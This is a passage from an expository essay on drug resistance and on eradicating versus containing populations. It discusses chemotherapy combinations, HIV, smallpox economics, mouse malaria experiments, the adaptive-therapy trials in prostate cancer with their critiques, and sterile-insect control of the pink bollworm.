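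Trials in breast cancer support this advice. Strobl and colleagues cite one in which patients received chemotherapy after surgery, either every two weeks or every three. The two-week schedule reduced the yearly probability of recurrence by 26 per cent and of death by 31 per cent. Drago and Norton add that more than two dozen later trials, with over 37,000 patients, confirmed the principle, though Norton is not a neutral judge of it. But very high doses followed by a bone-marrow transplant, another idea from Skipper's work, failed in breast cancer. The evidence is therefore better for frequent treatment of a small remnant than for ever larger doses.

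### Why several drugs change the odds

The fixed fraction applies only to cells that the drug can kill. Suppose that one cell in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. A tumour of a billion cells then contains about 1,000 cells that resist A and 1,000 that resist B. But only one cell in a trillion resists both, so about one such tumour in 1,000 contains a cell that resists both drugs. In the rest, doctors can kill every cell by giving both drugs together for enough rounds.

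The result is very different if they give A alone until it fails. The 1,000 cells that resist A can grow back into a tumour of a billion, and about 1,000 of those will also resist B. Switching to B at that point leaves cells that neither drug can kill. (Some researchers now propose a quick second strike while the tumour is still small, which is meant to avoid this.)

A larger tumour needs more drugs. A trillion cells would contain about one that resists both A and B, so doctors would need a third independent drug to make a resistant survivor unlikely. In the 1980s James Goldie and Andrew Coldman used similar reasoning to argue for early treatment. In a simple version of their model, with one resistant mutant per million cell births, a tumour of 100,000 cells has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no resistant cell. At a million cells the chance is 37 per cent, and at ten million it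 is less than one in 10,000. Goldie and Coldman also advised doctors to alternate between drug combinations when patients could not take them all at once, but Strobl and colleagues find little clinical support for the pair's detailed recommendations. In a breast cancer trial that Drago and Norton describe, a full course of one treatment followed by a full course of another worked better than alternation.

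Calculations like these fail when the two kinds of resistance are not independent, because a single change may protect a cell against several drugs. If one in a hundred of the cells that resist A also resisted B, the tumour of a billion cells would contain ten doubly resistant cells instead of 0.001. Dykes and Waud describe a mouse leukaemia, selected for resistance to melphalan, that also resisted about half of the 15 drugs in their comparison, including some from quite different chemical families. A line resistant to cyclophosphamide stayed sensitive to every drug in the comparison from outside cyclophosphamide's own family, and seemed unusually sensitive to one of them. Doctors therefore have to choose the drugs in a combination carefully.

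A drug combination can also fail if some of its drugs do not reach all the cancer cells. In mice, vincristine, doxorubicin and several other drugs injected into the abdomen worked against leukaemia there but had no effect on leukaemia in the brain. If only one drug in a combination reaches the brain, the leukaemia cells there are treated with that drug alone.

Some cells survive treatment for a time without any inherited resistance. These persister cells divide slowly or not at all, and they can later give rise to permanently resistant cells. Some cancer drugs push cells into this state, and *Sharp transitions between optimal therapy regimes reveal robust dosing strategies* (Gunnarsson, 2026) models how this affects the best dose. In the model, the maximum dose is still best if the drug creates persisters at the same doses that kill cells, or at lower ones. If it creates them mainly at higher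 doses, a continuous low dose is better. If the drug instead keeps persisters from returning to the sensitive state, at doses too low to kill cells, high doses with pauses are best.

### Childhood leukaemia

Childhood leukaemia is the best evidence that a combination of drugs can eradicate a cancer that no drug cured on its own. In 1948 Sidney Farber and colleagues in Boston reported the first remissions, in children treated with drugs that block the vitamin folic acid, but the remissions were brief. DeVita and Chu report that by about 1960 single drugs produced complete remissions in about a quarter of children, and that these lasted only months.

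Chabner and Roberts (2005), in *Chemotherapy and the war on cancer*, report that in 1965 James Holland, Emil Freireich and Emil Frei showed that four drugs together (methotrexate, vincristine, mercaptopurine and prednisone) could produce long remissions in children with leukaemia. Doctors had already combined drugs against tuberculosis for the same reason: a second drug that works differently is likely to kill bacteria that survive the first. Some children were cured, but in many the leukaemia came back in the brain. From 1967 Donald Pinkel's group at St Jude hospital in Memphis added radiation to the head and injections into the spinal fluid, and about half of the children in that trial became long-term survivors.

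Five-year survival continued to rise, from 83.7 per cent among young patients who entered North American trials in 1990 to 1994 to 90.4 per cent among those who entered in 2000 to 2005, according to a 2012 report by Hunger and colleagues on 21,626 patients. The James Lind Library's *Observations of unprecedented remissions following novel treatment for acute leukemia in children* puts the share cured at about 85 per cent by 2010. Combining drugs explains only part of this improvement, because platelet transfusions and antibiotics also made intensive treatment less deadly.

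Adults with the same type of leukaemia have done much worse. Strobl and colleagues report that more than three-quarters have no visible disease after four to six weeks of chemotherapy, but only about 30 per cent are cured. A very large initial reduction in cancer cells is therefore weak evidence that treatment will eliminate them all.

Gatenby's argument that doctors should stop trying to cure a cancer after hundreds of failures would have applied to childhood leukaemia in the 1950s. In *The Formative Years of Medical Oncology in the United States*, DeVita and Canellos describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which doctors left advanced cancer untreated because it was incurable, and it stayed incurable because they did not treat it. But the eventual cure for childhood leukaemia came from new drugs in new combinations, not from more attempts with the old ones. Past failures are therefore a better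 reason to stop repeating a treatment than to give up on a cure.

### HIV: suppression without a cure

In HIV, a combination of drugs can defeat resistance without eradicating the virus. Perelson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that an untreated patient produces about ten billion virus particles a day. At the mutation rate given earlier, three in 100,000 per letter, any particular pair of changes would arise together about nine times a day, but a particular set of three only about once in ten years. If resistance to each of three drugs takes a separate single-letter change, a virus that resists all three is therefore very unlikely to appear in one step. Combinations of three drugs, which came into use in 1996, usually reduce the virus in the blood below the level standard tests can detect and can keep it there for decades.

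HIV returns in most patients within weeks of stopping treatment because it inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived immune cells, where it can lie dormant. The drugs stop the virus from infecting new cells but do not kill cells that already carry it. Janet Siliciano and colleagues found in 2003 that the number of these dormant cells halves only about every 44 months. At that rate, a million of them would take more than 70 years to disappear. A child in Mississippi who had received drugs from soon after birth went without them for more than two years with no detectable virus before it came back. Bone-marrow transplants have cured a few HIV patients who also had cancer, but they are far too dangerous for general use.

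Doctors treating HIV suppress all of the virus as completely as they can, rather than keeping susceptible virus alive to compete with resistant virus. The remaining virus produces few new variants because it hardly reproduces. Treatment still resembles containment in having no end date. If a patient misses too many doses, the virus multiplies in the presence of the drugs, which is when resistance is most likely to evolve.

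### Smallpox and the price of zero

The economist Scott Barrett developed the economic case for eradication in *Eradication versus Control* (2004) and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007). A country that reduces a disease by 99 per cent prevents most of the deaths, but it can stop paying for vaccination only after the last case.

Suppose that control and the remaining illness cost c a year, the interest rate is r, and a campaign with a probability p of success costs E. Ending a yearly cost of c for ever is worth c/r today, so the campaign is worthwhile if

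p × c/r > E

Barrett puts the cost of the smallpox campaign that began in 1967 at $298 million and the benefit of its success at $1.42 billion a year. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is worth about $47 billion, or 159 times the cost. By this calculation, the campaign would have been worth trying even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

For most diseases, the result would be less favourable. If control is cheap, or if the last cases are very expensive to find, the same inequality favours control. An eradication attempt that stops just short still saves lives but loses the main financial benefit. Barrett emphasises that success depends on the country that does least, because one remaining source of infection obliges every other country to keep vaccinating. Rich countries therefore had a financial reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones.

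Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and survivors did not go on carrying the virus. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A year later, Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox she had caught at a university in Birmingham, England, that kept the virus for research.

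The success shows that people can find and remove the last survivors of a threat worldwide when each one is visible. It shows little about whether a campaign can eradicate a threat before resistance spreads, because no strain that could escape the vaccine ever spread.

### Resistance, toxicity and hidden survivors

If a million of the patient's trillion leukaemia cells already resist the drug, four rounds of it leave about one susceptible cell and all the resistant ones, much as in the colony of bacteria. Eradication is still possible if other drugs can kill the resistant cells, but more rounds of the first drug will not achieve it.

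In *Strategies for tumor elimination and control under immune evasion and chemotherapy resistance*, Mokari and Morsky (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a model of lymphoma that includes the immune system. A small remnant dies out only if treatment and immune cells together can make every type of tumour cell decline, so treatment must be strong enough for the type that is hardest to kill. At the model's default values, if no cells resist chemotherapy, the drug has to kill cells at about 84 per cent of the tumour's natural growth rate. If one type dies at only half the normal rate under the drug, and grows 30 per cent more slowly because of its resistance, the figure rises to about 109 per cent. If that type is completely resistant, no dose is enough, and higher doses make things worse because they kill immune cells.

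Patients may also be unable to finish treatment. Chabner and Roberts note that chemotherapy can damage almost every organ, and that some of the drugs can themselves cause leukaemia. According to Strobl and colleagues, side effects often force doctors to reduce or delay later doses, when a cure is within reach. If the patient in the example had to stop after three rounds, the remaining 1,000 cells would need about 30 doublings to return to a trillion. That could give the patient months or years of extra life, but they would have suffered the side effects and would still have the disease.

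Hidden survivors are a problem even when every cell is susceptible. Modern tests for leukaemia are much better than those of the 1960s, but even the most sensitive can find only about one cancer cell among a million normal ones. Bone marrow contains around a trillion cells, so a patient with a clear test could still have up to a million leukaemia cells. If each round of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of them, it would take three more rounds to make a survivor unlikely. Doctors have to give those rounds without being able to detect any remaining cells, and some of the patients will already have been cured. In the example, 37 per cent of patients have no leukaemia cells left after the fourth round, but everyone has to go through the fifth because no test can identify which patients are cured.

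## Do spared survivors restrain the resistant? Experiments and cancer trials

Researchers struggle to observe in patients whether susceptible members of a population hold back resistant ones, because routine tests seldom tell the two types apart and no doctor could deliberately infect someone with both. The clearest experiments use mice and bacteria, where researchers can mix the types in known proportions and count each later.

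### Mixed malaria infections in mice

Many of these experiments use *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite of rodents, and the old malaria drug pyrimethamine. In an early example, *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment*, de Roode, Culleton and colleagues (2004) infected mice with both a susceptible and a resistant strain. In untreated mice, the susceptible strain kept the resistant strain's numbers down and made it less likely to reach mosquitoes that fed on the mice. In treated mice, the resistant strain spread to mosquitoes as well as it would have without a competitor.

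Wargo, Huijben and colleagues (2007), in *Competitive release and facilitation of drug-resistant parasites after therapeutic chemotherapy*, compared a treatment that removed all or nearly all of the susceptible parasites in mice with a weaker one that did not. After the stronger treatment, the resistant parasites became more numerous than in mice that had never carried a susceptible strain. The loss of competitors cannot explain all of this increase, since it should only raise the resistant parasites to the level they reach on their own. The earlier infection must also have somehow made the mice easier for them to grow in. After the weaker treatment, the surviving susceptible parasites still partly suppressed the resistant ones.

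A lighter treatment is of little use if it leaves the patient ill, so Huijben and colleagues measured both resistance and health in their 2013 study, which used 72 mice in two experiments. In the first, they gave each mouse about ten resistant parasites and a million susceptible ones. In the second, they added about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible infection was at its peak, so that fewer than one parasite in ten million was resistant. That is close to the rarity of a new mutation. On the sixth day, some mice began an aggressive course of a full dose daily for five or seven days. Others received a single full dose, a single half dose or nothing.

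In untreated mice, the resistant parasites barely rose above the detection limit of a genetic test. Their numbers rose with each step up in treatment. The estimated chance that they would infect a mosquito was 162 times as high after the aggressive course as after the half dose. Untreated mice lost the most weight and became the most anaemic, but those given the half dose did at least as well as those given the aggressive course. In the first experiment, the aggressively treated mice became anaemic again when the resistant parasites returned.

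Huijben and colleagues did not feed mosquitoes on these mice, so the figure of 162 is an estimate from the density of the parasite's transmissible stages. A separate study, *Enhanced Transmission of Drug-Resistant Parasites to Mosquitoes following Drug Treatment*, makes the estimate more believable. In it, Bell, Huijben and colleagues (2012) found that susceptible parasites could prevent rare resistant ones from reaching mosquitoes until a drug removed the susceptible ones. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* reports the same effect for a drug other than pyrimethamine, artesunate, which belongs to the group now most important against human malaria. The resistant parasites in that study were only slower to die, but they still reached their highest numbers in the most heavily treated mice.

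The groups were small, and deaths and failed infections reduced one group of eight mice to five. Huijben and colleagues also infected the mice with resistant parasites, so their results do not show how often spared parasites would have produced new resistant ones. A susceptible parasite may hold back a resistant one by using up red blood cells or by provoking an immune response that attacks both strains. Susceptible tumour cells would not necessarily provoke such a response. For human malaria, Wargo and colleagues had only correlations in field data to suggest that susceptible parasites hold back resistant ones.

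### Bacteria held at a fixed density

Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, ran a test without an immune system. They grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* in small stirred vials with a constant flow of fresh nutrients. One vial held a mixture of susceptible and resistant cells. Every three minutes a computer checked the density of bacteria in this vial and added an antibiotic, doxycycline, if it had risen above a chosen threshold. A second vial held the same number of resistant cells but no susceptible ones, and received the same doses at the same times. Any difference between the two vials therefore came from the susceptible cells.

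In the main experiment, the threshold was about half to two-thirds of the density that the vials could support, and one cell in ten was resistant at the start. Resistant cells alone passed the threshold within six to nine hours. The mixed population stayed below it for the whole experiment, more than 18 hours, in all runs but one. Hansen and colleagues then halved the threshold and started with the same number of resistant cells but fewer susceptible ones. The mixed population passed the new threshold about as quickly as the resistant cells alone. The formulas for containment predict this loss of benefit in a sparse population. If the susceptible cells had been slowing the resistant ones in some way unrelated to crowding, the benefit might have survived at the lower density.

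Some features of the set-up favoured containment. The flow of nutrients washed out about 0.4 per cent of the cells every minute, while uncrowded resistant cells grew by about 1.5 per cent a minute without the drug. Once crowding and the drug had together cut that growth by three-quarters, the outflow removed resistant cells about as fast as they multiplied. Crowding would have to slow growth more in a tumour where few cells die. The experiments were also too short, and the mutation rate too low, for spared susceptible cells to produce many new resistant ones. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the situations where theory predicts that sparing cells does harm. By the end, the mixed vials contained mostly resistant cells, so containment had delayed their takeover without preventing it.

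### Why neither high nor low doses always win

These experiments began with resistance already present. Day and Read also allowed for mutants that arise during treatment, in a single expression for the chance that resistance takes hold in a patient:

P = 1 − e^(−H), where H = D + S

D is the contribution of resistant mutants that appear during treatment. If every mutant has the same chance π of multiplying to harmful numbers, D is the expected number of mutants times π. S is the contribution of resistant germs present at the start, and equals −n ln(1 − π) for n of them. A stronger dose lowers the number of mutants. It also raises π by removing competitors, until the dose is so strong that even resistant germs struggle to grow.

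The invented figures below show the result when no resistant germs are present at the start.

| Dose | Expected mutants | Chance that each takes hold | Chance of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Medium | 1.5 | 50% | 53% |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Very high | 0.1 | 20% | 2% |

The very high dose is the best choice if the patient can tolerate it. If the patient can tolerate no more than the high dose, the low dose is better, provided it is enough to treat the illness. The case for the low dose is stronger if some germs are resistant at the start. With five resistant germs, the chance of resistance would be 30 per cent at the low dose and 99 per cent at the high dose.

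Day and Read simulated two infections that differed only in how much drug it took to stop the resistant strain. The highest tolerable dose could suppress that strain in the first infection, where it was the best choice, but not in the second, where the lowest effective dose was best. In the second infection, high doses led to a few large outbreaks of resistant germs, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small to matter. In most of the published experiments Day and Read reviewed, resistance emerged most often at intermediate doses, as their theory predicts.

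Malaria in the mice resembles the second infection, because none of the doses could do much to the resistant parasites. HIV under combination treatment resembles the first. The mouse experiments therefore support low doses only where the strongest treatment a patient can tolerate would leave resistant survivors.

### The Moffitt trial in prostate cancer

The first trial of adaptive therapy in patients began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center, where Gatenby works. It enrolled men with metastatic prostate cancer that had become castration-resistant, meaning it grew even though standard hormone treatment had stopped the testicles from making testosterone. At this stage some cancer cells make their own testosterone, and the drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme they need to make it. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues designed the trial using a model of three cell types (*Integrating evolutionary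 dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, 2017). The first makes testosterone, the second lives on testosterone made by the first, and the third needs none. Abiraterone works against the first two, but the third is resistant.

Each man took a full daily dose of abiraterone until his PSA, the blood marker of tumour size, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped, and started again when his PSA had returned to its original level. Doctors measured PSA every four to six weeks and took scans every 12 weeks. The men continued their standard hormone treatment throughout and paused only abiraterone and prednisone, the steroid given with it. A full cycle lasted from three months to more than a year, which is one reason the researchers did not use a fixed timetable.

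The trial was not randomized. The researchers compared its patients with 16 other men at Moffitt who took abiraterone continuously. Their PSA had also fallen by more than half, and they would have qualified for the trial, but they had either started treatment before it opened or chosen not to join. The interim report in 2017 covered 11 trial patients, and *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) covered all 17.

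| | Adaptive, 2017 | Continuous, 2017 | Adaptive, 2022 | Continuous, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression on scans | At least 27 months | 14 months | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | Not reported | Not reported | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Abiraterone used, compared with continuous dosing | 47% | 100% | 54% | 100% |

By 2017, scans had shown progression in one of the 11 trial patients and in 14 of the 16 men on continuous treatment. By 2022, all 16 men on continuous treatment had died, while seven of the 17 trial patients were alive. Four of those seven were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months. Adaptive therapy saved about $70,000 per patient per year, according to an economic analysis. Even if it only matched continuous treatment, patients would benefit from taking half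 as much of the drug.

The difference in time to progression partly reflects how progression was defined. If a trial patient's scans showed growth during a break from abiraterone, he resumed the drug and stayed in the trial, because only growth on the drug counted as failure. The men in the comparison group were always on the drug, so the first growth on their scans counted. This rule makes sense for adaptive therapy, since regrowth during a break is part of the plan, but it gives the trial patients extra chances to avoid being counted as failures.

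Overall survival does not have this problem, and it differed by 27 months. The estimated risk of death at any time was 59 per cent lower with adaptive therapy (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 80 per cent lower). The 2022 report gives a p-value below 0.001, but an interval that wide would normally go with a value of about 0.01, so the evidence against chance is reasonable but weaker than the reported value suggests. A bigger worry than chance is that patients and doctors chose who would be in the comparison group.

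### Mistry's objections and the reply

Hitesh Mistry, a pharmacy researcher at the University of Manchester, objected first in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021) that the 2017 report of the interim results did not describe the two groups well enough to show that they were alike. It gave no measurements of haemoglobin or the enzymes lactate dehydrogenase and alkaline phosphatase, which doctors can use to partly predict how a man will do on abiraterone. If the trial patients had been healthier at the start, they might have lasted longer on any schedule.

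*Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) gives details of each patient. The two groups had similar tumour grades, and the cancer had spread to bone in 14 men in each group. Average PSA before abiraterone was 36.5 in the comparison group and 29.7 in the trial, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Haemoglobin was above 10 in every patient. But doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, and the reply gives no figures for alkaline phosphatase. The objection therefore still stands for two of the three measurements Mistry named.

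Mistry's second objection was to the 2017 report's comparison of the Moffitt patients with 546 men who had taken abiraterone continuously in a large earlier trial. Those men's median time to progression on scans was 16.5 months. They had enrolled before taking any of the drug, whereas the Moffitt patients could join only after abiraterone had lowered their PSA by more than half, which excluded men for whom it did not work. Zhang and colleagues conceded that they could not identify a matching subgroup in the large trial, and that the longer control at Moffitt could reflect how patients were selected. They said they had added the 16 local patients for this reason.

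The 16 men in the second group had also all responded to the drug, so they should have done better than the 546 unselected men, yet their median time to progression was about two months shorter. Patients in ordinary care often do worse than patients in large trials, and the 2022 report cites a median of 13 months from one such group. But the 16 men may also have had a worse outlook than the men who joined the adaptive therapy trial. The 2017 analysis also included only trial patients who had been enrolled for more than ten months. If any had left earlier because their cancer progressed, excluding them would have made adaptive therapy look more effective than it was.

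Mistry concluded that there was no evidence that adaptive therapy was superior and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a proper randomised trial had been done. Zhang and colleagues agreed that the result needed confirmation. They said their study was a pilot, never meant to have a randomised control group, and that they had planned a randomised trial next. By then doctors had begun giving abiraterone earlier in the disease, so fewer men reached the castration-resistant stage without having taken it. Moffitt started a second small trial in the earlier stage instead.

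Mistry is right about the limits of what the data can prove, but "no evidence" is too strong. A hidden imbalance between the groups would have to be large to explain a 27-month difference in median survival, and Mistry wrote before the 2022 figures were available. The results justify running a randomised trial, but not changing standard treatment.

### Whether competition explains the result

Even a real survival benefit would not show that susceptible cells had restrained resistant ones. Nobody counted resistant cells in these patients. PSA comes from both types, so the researchers had to infer the make-up of each tumour by fitting their model to the rise and fall of PSA. For this they merged the two susceptible types into one. With S and R for the susceptible and resistant cells and K for the carrying capacity, resistant cells in the model grow at a rate proportional to

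R × [1 − (R + αS)/K]

The number α measures how strongly a susceptible cell crowds a resistant one, relative to another resistant cell. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that α was about 2, but the best fit to the patients' data was about 6. While resistant cells are rare, they decline if susceptible cells fill more than 1/α of the carrying capacity, which is half when α is 2 and a sixth when α is 6. The original model predicted that every tumour would escape after two to 20 cycles. The new model predicts that three or four well-timed cycles would nearly eliminate the resistant cells, and that control could in theory last indefinitely.

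Zhang and colleagues suggest that this has happened in the four men who were still cycling after more than four years. They attribute the other patients' progression to overtreatment. A scan had to confirm a response before treatment could pause, but scans came only every three months, so some men stayed on abiraterone until their PSA was below a tenth of its original level. In simulations, these delays in stopping the drug let resistant cells take over, while delays in restarting it did little harm. Simulated control lasted longest when treatment stopped after a 20 per cent fall in PSA, less long after a 50 per cent fall, and shortest after an 80 per cent fall.

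All of this fits the theory of containment but doesn't test it independently. The researchers set the crowding effect of resistant cells on susceptible ones at 1 and gave every patient the same value of α. They estimated that susceptible cells grew by 1.56 per cent a day and resistant cells by 0.91 per cent, and took the difference as a sign that resistance slows growth. But they estimated the first rate from PSA before treatment and the second from PSA after continuous treatment had failed, when much else about the tumour may have changed. They also argue that resistant cells must be weaker because they are rare before treatment, but a type that arose recently by mutation would be rare too, even if it had no disadvantage. The long-term survivors may be men who had very few resistant cells and would probably have done well on either schedule.

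### Trials in which breaks did not help

Doctors had tried breaks in prostate cancer treatment long before this, mainly to spare men the side effects of hormone therapy. The American research network SWOG ran the largest trial, SWOG 9346. Men with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer first had seven months of continuous hormone treatment, and 1,535 men whose PSA had fallen below 4 nanograms per millilitre were then randomly assigned to continuous or intermittent treatment. Men in the intermittent group stopped treatment and restarted when their PSA rose above 20, or above its original level if that had been lower than 20.

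Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues (2022), in *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial*, describe the result as statistically inconclusive. Median survival was seven months longer with continuous treatment than with breaks. The trial was meant to show that breaks raised the risk of death by no more than 20 per cent, the limit its designers had decided to accept. The data could neither rule out a larger increase nor establish that breaks shortened lives.

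The SWOG S1320 trial tested breaks in treatment for advanced melanoma with a mutation in the BRAF gene. Breaks had looked promising in mice, where some melanomas that resisted a BRAF drug had come to depend on it and shrank when researchers withdrew it. In the trial, patients took two drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib, for eight weeks. The 206 whose cancer had not progressed were then randomly assigned to continue without a break or to alternate three weeks off the drugs with five weeks on. The median time from assignment to progression or death was 9.0 months with continuous treatment and 5.5 months with breaks, according to results published in 2020. The difference was statistically significant by the lenient threshold chosen for the trial, but would have narrowly missed the usual one. Overall survival was about the same in the two groups.

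Supporters of adaptive therapy answer that neither trial tested their idea. West and colleagues distinguish adaptive therapy, in which each patient's tumour determines the timing, from intermittent therapy, which follows a preset plan. S1320 was clearly intermittent, since every patient took breaks by the calendar regardless of tumour size. SWOG 9346 is harder to classify, because the men's PSA determined when they stopped and restarted treatment. For that trial, supporters point to the initial seven months of treatment. In a 2017 simulation by Zhang and colleagues, that schedule killed nearly all the susceptible cells before the first break, leaving so few to compete that the resistant cells grew much as they would have under continuous treatment.

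The answer is fairly convincing for S1320, and the way trials measure progression may also have made the treatment breaks look worse. Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* that the usual rules judge a tumour by its diameter and call it progressing once it has grown by more than 20 per cent from its smallest size. A round tumour that shrinks to half its volume and then regrows to its original size has increased its diameter by 26 per cent. The usual rules count this as progression, although such regrowth is planned in adaptive therapy. Some of the earlier progression in S1320 may therefore have been the regrowth of cells that the drugs could still kill, which would be consistent with the similar overall survival. Even so, the trial does not support the simpler idea that less drug means less resistance.

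The answer is weaker for SWOG 9346. The simulation came four years after the trial's main results, so it explains a known outcome rather than predicting one. It also explains equal outcomes better than it explains a seven-month disadvantage, if that disadvantage is real. The Moffitt researchers have also applied the argument unevenly. In their first trial, treatment drove some patients' PSA to very low levels too. The 2022 report treats this as a flaw in the dosing, yet the group as a whole did much better than the men on continuous treatment. If a deep fall in PSA made SWOG 9346 useless as a test of adaptive therapy, it should have made part of the Moffitt trial useless as well.

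### Moffitt's second trial

This difficulty is greater in the second Moffitt trial, which enrolled men at the same early stage of metastatic disease as SWOG 9346 and shortened the initial treatment to keep more susceptible cells alive. The men took standard hormone treatment for 12 to 16 weeks, with abiraterone or a similar drug for eight to 12 of those weeks. They stopped once their PSA had fallen by more than 75 per cent. When the cancer progressed, doctors chose which drugs to restart based on testosterone as well as PSA, and stopped them again once PSA had fallen by at least half.

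By August 2022, after a median follow-up of 26 months, scans had shown progression during treatment in two of the 16 patients whom the researchers could assess, both at 28 months. The trial mainly tested whether at least some patients could follow such a schedule for a year, and all 16 did. Because it had no comparison group, it cannot show whether the schedule controls cancer for longer than other treatment would.

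The Moffitt trial's early measurements are more informative. By the end of the initial treatment, PSA had fallen by more than 90 per cent in every patient, and the median low point was 0.09 nanograms per millilitre, far below the limit of 4 used in SWOG 9346. The Moffitt researchers had cited the fall of PSA into the normal range in SWOG 9346 as confirmation that hardly any susceptible cells remained. By the same reasoning, their own shorter treatment had left hardly any either. They could reply that fewer cells died than the fall in PSA suggests, because low testosterone makes surviving cells produce less PSA. But then a low PSA is not good evidence that hardly any susceptible cells remained in SWOG 9346.

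The patients who kept the most susceptible cells also did not seem to gain the most. Two men whose tumours had disappeared from scans went more than a year without treatment before the disease progressed. The eight men who spent the least time on drugs all had very low PSA after the initial treatment. This may mean only that men with few resistant cells respond well to any treatment. But it does not look like the effect of competition, which should control the disease for longer when more susceptible cells remain.

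### The randomised trials

ANZadapt, the first fully randomised trial of adaptive therapy, began in 2023 in Australia and the Netherlands. Browning, Crossley and colleagues expect results in 2027 (*Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, 2026). The trial compares adaptive with continuous dosing in men with castration-resistant prostate cancer, the same stage as in the first Moffitt trial, to test whether adaptive dosing controls the disease for longer. Random assignment should deal with Mistry's main objection, since any difference in prognosis between the two groups will be due to chance. The definition of progression will still matter, for the reason Soboleva and colleagues give.

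A British trial that also began in 2023 is testing the idea in ovarian cancer that has returned after treatment but still responds to platinum drugs. Doctors adjust the dose of carboplatin to the tumour's response instead of switching it on and off. They can track the disease through CA125, a blood protein used in much the same way as PSA. Moffitt is running smaller trials in melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer) and rhabdomyosarcoma (a soft-tissue cancer). Many other cancers have no blood marker like CA125 or PSA, so doctors would have to rely on scans. They usually repeat scans only every three months, which the first Moffitt trial suggests is not often enough.

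PSA is a rough guide to tumour size. Browning and colleagues fitted a model to the records of 85 men from an older trial of intermittent treatment, allowing for measurement error. In a simulated patient whose tumour stayed the same size, measured PSA was about 20 per cent too low for several months. Adaptive therapy still delayed progression in the model for patients whose cancer would eventually progress. However, the model assumes that the two types of cell compete for the same space, so this result shows that the benefit can survive poor measurements if that competition is real, but it is not further evidence of the competition.

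Browning and colleagues also modelled the risk that a larger tumour will spread. If any cell on a tumour's surface can break away and start a new tumour, the risk of spread is proportional to the surface area, and so to the two-thirds power of the volume. A tumour held at three-quarters of its original volume would then seed new tumours nearly four times as fast as one reduced to a tenth. When they included this risk, adaptive therapy could do worse than continuous treatment even though it delayed progression. They assumed the link between size and spread rather than measured it, and the longer survival in the first Moffitt trial gives no sign of such harm. But those 17 men already had metastatic disease and are too few to rule it out.

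## Can a campaign reach zero before resistance spreads? Bollworm, malaria and polio

Sparing susceptible members of a population is pointless if a campaign can remove the whole population while resistant types are still rare. Unlike the smallpox campaign, those against the pink bollworm, the malaria parasite and the poliovirus test whether this is possible, because each target can change in ways that defeat a campaign. Cotton growers in the United States have eliminated the bollworm from their fields, and several countries around the Mekong river have almost no malaria left. The polio campaign has reduced wild cases to a few dozen a year but has not been able to eradicate the virus.

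### Sterile moths instead of refuges

The pink bollworm is a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls and eat the seeds, out of reach of most insecticide sprays. It was first detected in the United States in 1917 (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*). From 1996, growers in Arizona planted Bt cotton alongside refuges of ordinary cotton, which made up more than a quarter of the state's cotton crop each year until 2005. The refuges helped keep the insect susceptible to Bt cotton but also gave it food. *Transgenic cotton and sterile insect releases synergize eradication of pink bollworm* (Tabashnik and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Arizona still had more than two billion pink bollworms in 2005.

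California had used a different method since 1968. Workers reared huge numbers of moths, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft over the cotton fields of the San Joaquin Valley. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one has no offspring, so the releases achieved containment in the territorial sense, keeping the pest from settling in the valley for decades. Elsewhere the insect still cost the industry about $32 million a year in damage and control, according to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*. In the early 2000s growers therefore started an eradication programme in parts of Texas, New Mexico and northern Mexico, then extended it westwards. When it reached Arizona in 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed farmers there to stop planting refuges.

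Sterile moths can replace refuges, which supply resistant moths with harmless mates, because a resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring. Sterile moths also don't need unprotected cotton to feed on, so farmers could plant Bt cotton on all their land, leaving the larvae almost nothing safe to eat.

Each method also makes the other more effective. Suppose that wild moths would multiply fivefold in a generation if all their matings were fertile, and that they mate at random with wild and sterile moths. With W wild moths and S sterile ones, the next generation numbers

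5W × W/(W + S)

This is less than W only if there are more than four sterile moths for every wild one. Nine million sterile moths per generation would reduce a million wild moths to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and probably none. Unlike a drug that follows the log-kill law, the releases remove a larger fraction as the population shrinks, because wild moths have more trouble finding each other. The same releases would fail against three million wild moths, which would increase to 3.75 million.

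Now suppose that Bt cotton kills 70 per cent of the larvae, so that wild moths multiply by only 1.5. One sterile moth for every two wild ones is then enough, and nine million could turn back a population of nearly 18 million. Resistance to the toxin does not protect a moth from a sterile mate, so a single genetic change is unlikely to defeat both methods. (Wild females could in principle evolve to avoid sterile males, but that would be a separate change.)

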